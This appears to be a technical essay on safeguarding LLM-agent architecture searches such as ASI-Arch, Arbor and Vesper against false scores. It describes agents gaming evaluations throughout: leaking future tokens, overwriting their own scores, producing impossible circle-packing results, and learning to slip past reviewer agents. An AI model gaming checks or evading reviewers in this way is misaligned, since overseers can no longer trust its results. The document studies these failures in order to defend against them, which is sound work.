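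The small runs predicted the order of the survivors poorly. Of the 105, the candidate with the lowest loss at 20 million parameters did better than only 15 others at 340 million. The candidate with the best small-run benchmark score had led Gated DeltaNet, an improved version of DeltaNet, by 4.1 points. At the larger size it led by 1.3 points, near the middle of a range from 0.3 to 2.5. Luck probably contributed, because each small model answered only 500 questions per benchmark. An average over seven benchmarks then has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, although some of this error cancels when candidates are compared, since they all answer the same questions.

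Short training runs are also a problem in the second stage. A 340-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens gets about three tokens per parameter, compared with 50 for the small models. The larger runs test whether a design works at another size, but they still favour architectures that learn quickly.

### A capped score and a learned judge

The fitness in ASI-Arch is an average of three parts:

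fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_benchmark) + judge]

Each Δ is a candidate's improvement over the baseline. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is steepest near zero, so it magnifies small differences around the baseline and flattens extreme ones. The third part is a rating from a language model.

Suppose that x is half the improvement in per cent, a scale chosen only for illustration. A candidate that leaks future tokens lowers its loss by 9 per cent but does no better on the benchmarks. An honest one improves by 3 per cent on both. If the judge gives each of them 0.6, the fitness values are

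leaking: (0.989 + 0.500 + 0.6)/3 = 0.70

honest: (0.818 + 0.818 + 0.6)/3 = 0.75

Without the cap, the leaking candidate would lead by 9 to 6 when the raw percentages are added up. The cap stops an absurd value in one part from outweighing the other two. It doesn't help when the other parts are equal, since a false 9 per cent still beats a true 3 per cent. It also wouldn't change the ranking in a search that ranks candidates by a single number, because the sigmoid keeps their order.

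Drawing the parent at random from the top ten further limits the effect of a false score. The system refreshes its pool after every 50 new candidates, so a candidate that ranks first because of a false score is the parent of about five of the next 50. It would be the parent of all 50 if the search always modified the top-ranked candidate.

Liu and colleagues added the judge because they think a fitness based only on loss and benchmark scores invites reward hacking. The judge rates each design from 1 to 10 for its originality, complexity, correct implementation and convergence, with DeltaNet fixed at 5 and Gated DeltaNet at 10. But the search can also exploit a learned judge. If the judge overrates a fashionable component or a confident description, the search will produce more of them.

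The cap increases this risk as the search goes on. On the scale from the example, raising the loss improvement from 5 to 10 per cent adds 0.023 to the fitness, while one extra point from the judge adds 0.037. Once the leading candidates are all well above the baseline, the judge's score can therefore determine much of their order. It also contributes to the final ranking of the models.

Designers can test a judge by comparing its ratings of small candidates with the results of the same designs at larger sizes. If the ratings don't improve predictions of those results beyond what loss and benchmarks alone provide, they only give the search another score to exploit. It is safer to let the judge reject candidates but not reward them, and to leave its ratings out of the final choice.

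### Three checks for leaked tokens

Before training, another language model in ASI-Arch reads each candidate's code. It must check that no position can use information from later tokens, that computing time grows more slowly than the square of the text length, and that the code works with any batch size. It is instructed to be lenient with unusual ideas. If it finds a fault, it repairs the code and reports what was wrong. A separate monitor stops training runs that take far too long or reach a suspiciously low loss.

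This kind of review takes little effort and can catch a missing mask. It is less likely to catch faults that come from a combination of steps, such as the pair of output shifts that Kim and colleagues found.

The second check runs a text through the network, changes the later tokens and runs the text through again. The network's internal states at the earlier positions must stay the same, apart from rounding. Any other difference proves that information has travelled backwards from the later tokens. The check detects this whatever the cause, so it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the code.

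The check can still miss a leak if it changes tokens in the wrong places. For example, a layer might process text in blocks of 128 tokens and leak the next token at one position per block. Changing everything after a randomly chosen position exposes this leak only if the change starts right after the leaking position, which happens one time in 128. Twenty random starting points would find the leak about 15 per cent of the time, while 128 consecutive ones would always find it. If a layer mixes information between the texts in a batch, the check must change the other texts too.

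Even with 128 starting points and texts of 2,048 tokens, the check needs less than 0.01% of the computation for a small ASI-Arch run. But the system applied it only when candidates were scaled up to 340 million parameters. A leaking candidate that got past the code review could become a parent during the search and fail only much later. Running the check before the first training step would prevent this.

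The third check is a limit on the loss. ASI-Arch discards any candidate whose training loss is more than 10 per cent below the baseline's, on the assumption that such a large improvement probably comes from a leak. The baseline, DeltaNet, has a loss of 4.57, so the limit is 4.12.

Smaller leaks pass. If a leak let a design no better than DeltaNet predict one token in 16 perfectly, its loss would fall from 4.57 to 4.57 × 15/16, or 4.29. The design would have been the apparent leader, because the lowest small-run loss among the 105 published designs is 4.31, or 5.9 per cent below DeltaNet's. A leak is unlikely to explain the results of those 105 designs, because they had to pass the causality check.

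The rule would discard a real architecture that is 11 per cent better along with a leak, without anyone looking at either. It also depends heavily on the baseline. In a later comparison with the evolutionary system OpenEvolve, Liu and colleagues give DeltaNet's loss as 4.39 instead of 4.57 at the same model size and number of tokens, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The best ASI-Arch candidate in that comparison reached 4.10, which would pass against the 4.39 baseline, at 6.4 per cent lower, but fail against the 4.57 baseline, at 10.3 per cent lower.

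An unusually low loss is a good reason to investigate. The search can keep the candidate out of the parent pool until the causality check has run at every position in a block and someone has read the code. If the candidate is sound, it returns to the search with its score unchanged.

### What happened to the finalists' lead?

The five finalists beat the baseline by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used during the search, but by an average of 0.29 points on new benchmarks.

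Liu and colleagues interpret their results as real and general improvements in architecture. To support this, they ran a transfer test, turning regularities among the 105 designs into rules and applying them to three other families of language model. The average benchmark score rose by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. These figures are for a selected variant of each model, so the two small gains could easily be luck, but the gain for GLA is less likely to be.

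The finalists' lead may also have shrunk because of how they were selected. The search chose designs partly for their scores on the first set of benchmarks, so those scores partly reflect luck and perhaps features that suit only those benchmarks. The search did not use scores on the new benchmarks. If selection explains the whole drop, it accounts for 0.48 points of the original 0.77-point lead, or about three fifths.

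The results for Mamba2 count against such a simple calculation. People designed Mamba2 without this search, so its scores had no selection effect of this kind. Yet its lead over the same baseline also fell, from 0.71 points to −0.13, a larger drop than the finalists'. The new benchmarks may suit the baseline better, in which case the finalists held up fairly well. One comparison model can't settle this, and the paper reports no repeated training runs for the finalists, so the noise in either average is unknown.

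A fairer test would pick a few of the 105 designs at random and train them at the largest size alongside the five finalists. All of them come from the same search, but only the finalists went through the last round of selection. If the finalists lost much more of their lead on the new benchmarks than the random designs did, that round would be the likely cause.

The comparison also ignores differences in training speed and memory use. At 1.3 billion parameters, the finalists train at 68 to 82 per cent of DeltaNet's speed and need 16 to 23 gigabytes of memory instead of 11. In the time it takes to train a finalist, DeltaNet could process between 21 and 48 per cent more tokens. It is uncertain whether a lead of 0.29 points would remain if DeltaNet were trained on those extra tokens. Comparing models after the same training time, as Karpathy's autoresearch does, would make the score reflect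 differences in speed.

### Keeping the score out of the candidate's reach

ASI-Arch's agents can rewrite a layer but not the model's configuration or the training setup. This rules out shortcuts such as RecEvolve's smaller batches. A search that lets agents write whole training scripts needs to separate the script from the scoring:

1. The candidate's code trains in a closed environment that contains the training data but no validation answers, scoring code or internet connection.
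2. The evaluator gives the trained model the validation inputs and collects its predictions.
3. A separate process, on an account that the candidate can't access, compares the predictions with the answers and records the score.

The second and third steps matter even if the agent never sees the answers. If a candidate calculates its own loss, one faulty line can make it return zero. A language model can also get zero loss by reporting a probability of 1 for whichever token the evaluator checks. The scorer should instead take the model's raw outputs for the entire vocabulary and convert them into probabilities that sum to one. A model that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same high output then correctly gets a loss of 10.8.

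To test a language model for leaks, the scorer can reveal the text one token at a time, collecting a prediction before showing the next. If the loss is higher than when the model receives the whole passage at once, the model was using later tokens to make its predictions. This test is slow, but ten passages of 2,048 tokens are enough for a useful check. Even without reusing earlier calculations, that takes less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train a 20-million-parameter model on a billion tokens.

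Results in AIRA2 were much better when the researchers hid the labels and scored candidates in a separate container, but they also fixed the data splits at the same time, so isolating the scoring may not explain all of the improvement. Isolation doesn't correct for a lucky seed or a biased short run. It also doesn't stop a search from exploiting a flawed metric, because the separate scorer still computes the same metric.

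In Arbor, the research agent that adopts a new version only if it also improves on held-out data, Jin and colleagues combine this hurdle with a fixed evaluator. Agents can't change the data or the scoring code, but they work freely with a development score. In one task, agents had to improve the software around a language model that solves problems in a computer terminal:

| Agent | Gain on 36 development tasks | Gain on 53 held-out tasks |
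|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Claude Code | 16.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Arbor | 13.9 points | 7.6 points |

Claude Code gained the equivalent of six more solved tasks on the development set and one more on the held-out set. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, but the samples are small, and Arbor's held-out lead over Claude Code is three tasks. Arbor has an advantage in this comparison because its hurdle uses the same test set as the final report. Over 20 rounds, it can compare up to 20 candidates on that set, which reintroduces a little of the winner's curse. A third set of tasks, used once at the end, would remove this bias.

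Development scores held up better on the architecture task in the same study. Agents modified the autoresearch training code within a fixed time budget, and the final test used two new seeds. Arbor's loss was 1.029 in development and 1.028 in the test, compared with 1.098 for the original code. Claude Code's loss was 1.033 in both. These improvements appear to be much larger than the variation between seeds, so the search had less to gain from luck.

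### A reviewer that keeps suspects from having children

Vesper, the search framework in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, reviews candidates during the search. Once a candidate has a score, a second agent reads its code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Vesper bars flagged candidates from becoming parents.

The test problem was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that they don't overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634. Without the review, searches with the stronger of two language models produced scores above ten billion. The table compares the best scores with and without the review, leaving out any unreviewed score above 3:

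| Language model | Could agents query past trials? | Share flagged | Best score with review | Best score without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Yes | 16.6% | 2.631 | 2.636 |
| Stronger | No | 7.8% | 2.636 | 2.636 |
| Weaker | Yes | 0% | 2.612 | 2.636 |
| Weaker | No | 0% | 2.627 | 2.636 |

These scores don't support the paper's conclusion that the review improved the stronger model's search. The simple cut-off at 3 did at least as well in every row. With the stronger model, the review also used so much of the fixed token budget that there were about a quarter fewer candidates. This overhead should matter less in architecture search, where training usually takes far more computation than reading code.

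The cut-off works so well because geometry limits the score. The circles' total area can't exceed the square's, which is 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so 26 circles can reach at most √(26/π), or 2.88. Any higher score must be false. Unlike ASI-Arch's 10 per cent rule, this kind of limit can never rule out a breakthrough. Accuracy has such a limit at 100 per cent, but no one knows the lowest possible loss for ordinary text. Even a strict limit leaves a gap, here between 2.64 and 2.88, where a false score would look like a record.

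The paper also concludes that more capable models exploit the evaluation more often, but it tested only two models on one problem, with two runs per setting, which is weak evidence for a general rule. It doesn't report how many exploits the reviewer missed or how many legitimate programs the reviewer flagged. Vesper's agents edit code that includes a copy of the evaluation code, so isolating the evaluation might have prevented some of the exploits that the reviewer had to find.

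Suppose 80 of 1,000 candidates tamper with their scores and the reviewer catches 95 per cent of them. Four get through, and if they have the highest scores, the search will still return one of them. If the reviewer also mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the 920 honest candidates, it removes 46 of them.

The search can also learn to get past a reviewer. Exploits that the reviewer misses survive and become the parents of later candidates. Detailed feedback makes this easier. ASI-Arch tells its agent why a candidate failed the code review so that the agent can rewrite it. This helps with honest mistakes but could also teach an agent how to hide a deliberate exploit. Designers can reduce the risk by not telling the agent why a candidate was suspected of an exploit, and by having a person read a sample of the candidates that passed, especially those with the highest scores.

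### Baselines and training recipes

A correct score may still be due to the search space, better training settings or a lucky run rather than the search method. Two controls are to compare the search with random search in the same space and to train all the architectures with the same recipe. Li and Talwalkar (2019) and Yang and colleagues (2020) are standard references for these controls.

Jeong and colleagues ran both controls for AgentNAS, in which a language model also designs the space for the conventional search. In that space, evolutionary search and random search each won on three of six tasks. On CIFARTile, a task made of tiled images, random search reached an error of 11.3 per cent after 160 evaluations, compared with 69.1 per cent after 1,000 evaluations in einspace, an older and much broader search space. Had they compared AgentNAS only with earlier systems, they could have credited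 evolution with gains that came mostly from a better search space.

Their test of the training recipe gave a more mixed result. The table gives test errors, where lower is better, for an evolutionary search in einspace and for AgentNAS with two different recipes:

| Task | einspace | AgentNAS, own recipe | AgentNAS, einspace's recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical images | 66.4% | 38.7% | 58.8% |
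| CIFARTile | 37.2% | 8.5% | 18.0% |
| Chess results | 38.1% | 31.4% | 30.8% |
| Fluid flow | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.017 |

Using the same recipe for both systems cut AgentNAS's lead on spherical images from 28 points to under 8 and eliminated it on fluid flow. The architectures clearly helped on the other tasks, but letting each system use its own recipe would have overstated how much. A shared recipe isn't perfectly fair either, because it can suit one architecture better than another. Reporting both comparisons, as Jeong and colleagues do, gives readers a better idea of the range of results.

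They also repeated the whole process with ten seeds. The conventional search improved the language model's design for spherical images by 6.4 points in the single run behind their main results, but by an average of only 2.2 points over the ten seeds. The improvement was statistically significant on three of the six tasks, and on the other three the average test error got slightly worse.

An evaluation should also account for how many valid candidates each system produces. In the comparison with OpenEvolve, both systems had 120 attempts, but ASI-Arch produced about 45 valid designs and OpenEvolve about ten. Liu and colleagues compare the best loss from each. Even if all the designs were equally good and differed only by noise, the best of 45 would beat the best of ten by about two thirds of a standard deviation on average. Producing more valid designs is a real advantage, but comparing the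 average loss of the valid designs would show whether they were also better.

Checklists help readers find such problems. In the best-known one for architecture search, Marius Lindauer and Frank Hutter ask researchers to release their code, compare methods under the same conditions and report repeated runs. A checklist can show that a control is missing, but not whether the metric measures the right thing. For searches run by language-model agents, it would also make sense to report how many candidates failed each safeguard, what the agents could read and change, and whether anyone inspected the winning candidate's code.

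### A protocol for 1,000 evaluations

The following plan combines these defences for a search with a budget of 1,000 short training runs. It assumes that full training takes as much compute as ten short runs, and that scores vary by 0.3 points between seeds.

| Stage | Cost in short runs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test the evaluator | 30 | Safeguards that don't work, underestimated noise | Faults that nobody thought of |
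| 2. Score random candidates | 100 | Success that comes from the search space | Bias shared by all short runs |
| 3. Search with isolation and automatic checks | 500 | Most tampering, look-ahead leaks, impossible scores | Lucky seeds, short-run bias, subtle metric flaws |
| 4. Score 20 finalists on five new seeds | 100 | Lucky seeds | Errors that recur in every short run |
| 5. Train four finalists and the baseline fully, three times each | 150 | Finalists that only learn quickly | Slow learners that the search has already rejected |
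| 6. Train three designs four more times and use the test set once | 120 | Exaggerated final scores | Flaws in the metric itself |

In stage 1, twenty runs of the baseline with different seeds measure the noise to within about 16 per cent. The other ten runs test candidates with deliberate faults, such as a script that overwrites its own score or a setting that makes the test easier. If the evaluator catches all ten, it could still miss up to 26 per cent of such faults (the 95 per cent upper confidence limit). Designers should therefore add many more faults that need no training, such as layers with small leaks at different positions.

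**Stage 2.** The random candidates serve as both a baseline and the first population of the search. They get the same training recipe and checks as all later candidates. Their scores also show how widely quality varies, which the designers need to know to shrink the winner's score.

In the third stage, each candidate must pass the causality check before it trains, and the scoring runs in a separate process. A candidate is rejected if its score is beyond a proven limit. If the score is merely surprising, the candidate stays out of the parent pool until a reviewer has read its code. These checks add little computation, but reading the code takes reviewers' time, so the threshold for a surprising score should depend on the noise and the spread measured in the first two stages.

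**Stage 4.** The 20 finalists are the best 15 candidates from the guided search and the best five random candidates. Averaging five new runs for each finalist reduces the noise in its score from 0.3 to 0.13 points.

In stage 5, the designers fully train the best three guided candidates and the best random one. They then choose the guided candidate with the best validation score. They could also check a random sample of rejected candidates for slow learners, but would then be able to train fewer finalists.

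**Stage 6.** The last step compares the chosen candidate, the best random candidate and the baseline, using new seeds and untouched test data. With four runs each, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.21 points, so a lead of 0.4 is convincing but a lead of 0.2 isn't. For a single design, a lead of 0.29 points would need about nine runs on each side to be convincing. If the random candidate does as well as the guided one, the search strategy has added little. A win for the guided candidate is weaker evidence that the strategy helped, because the guided search had five times as many tries.

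The plan leaves 600 runs for finding new candidates instead of 1,000. For a random search whose candidates have a true spread of 0.4 points, this lowers the expected quality of the best candidate by only about 0.06 points. A guided search that is still improving after 600 runs would lose more. If nobody has checked the evaluator before, it makes sense to start with a 50-run trial and closely examine how the winners got their scores.

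All six stages use the same metric, so none of them can correct it if it measures the wrong thing. Correcting it takes a separate measure, such as Google's live test of the RecEvolve model.
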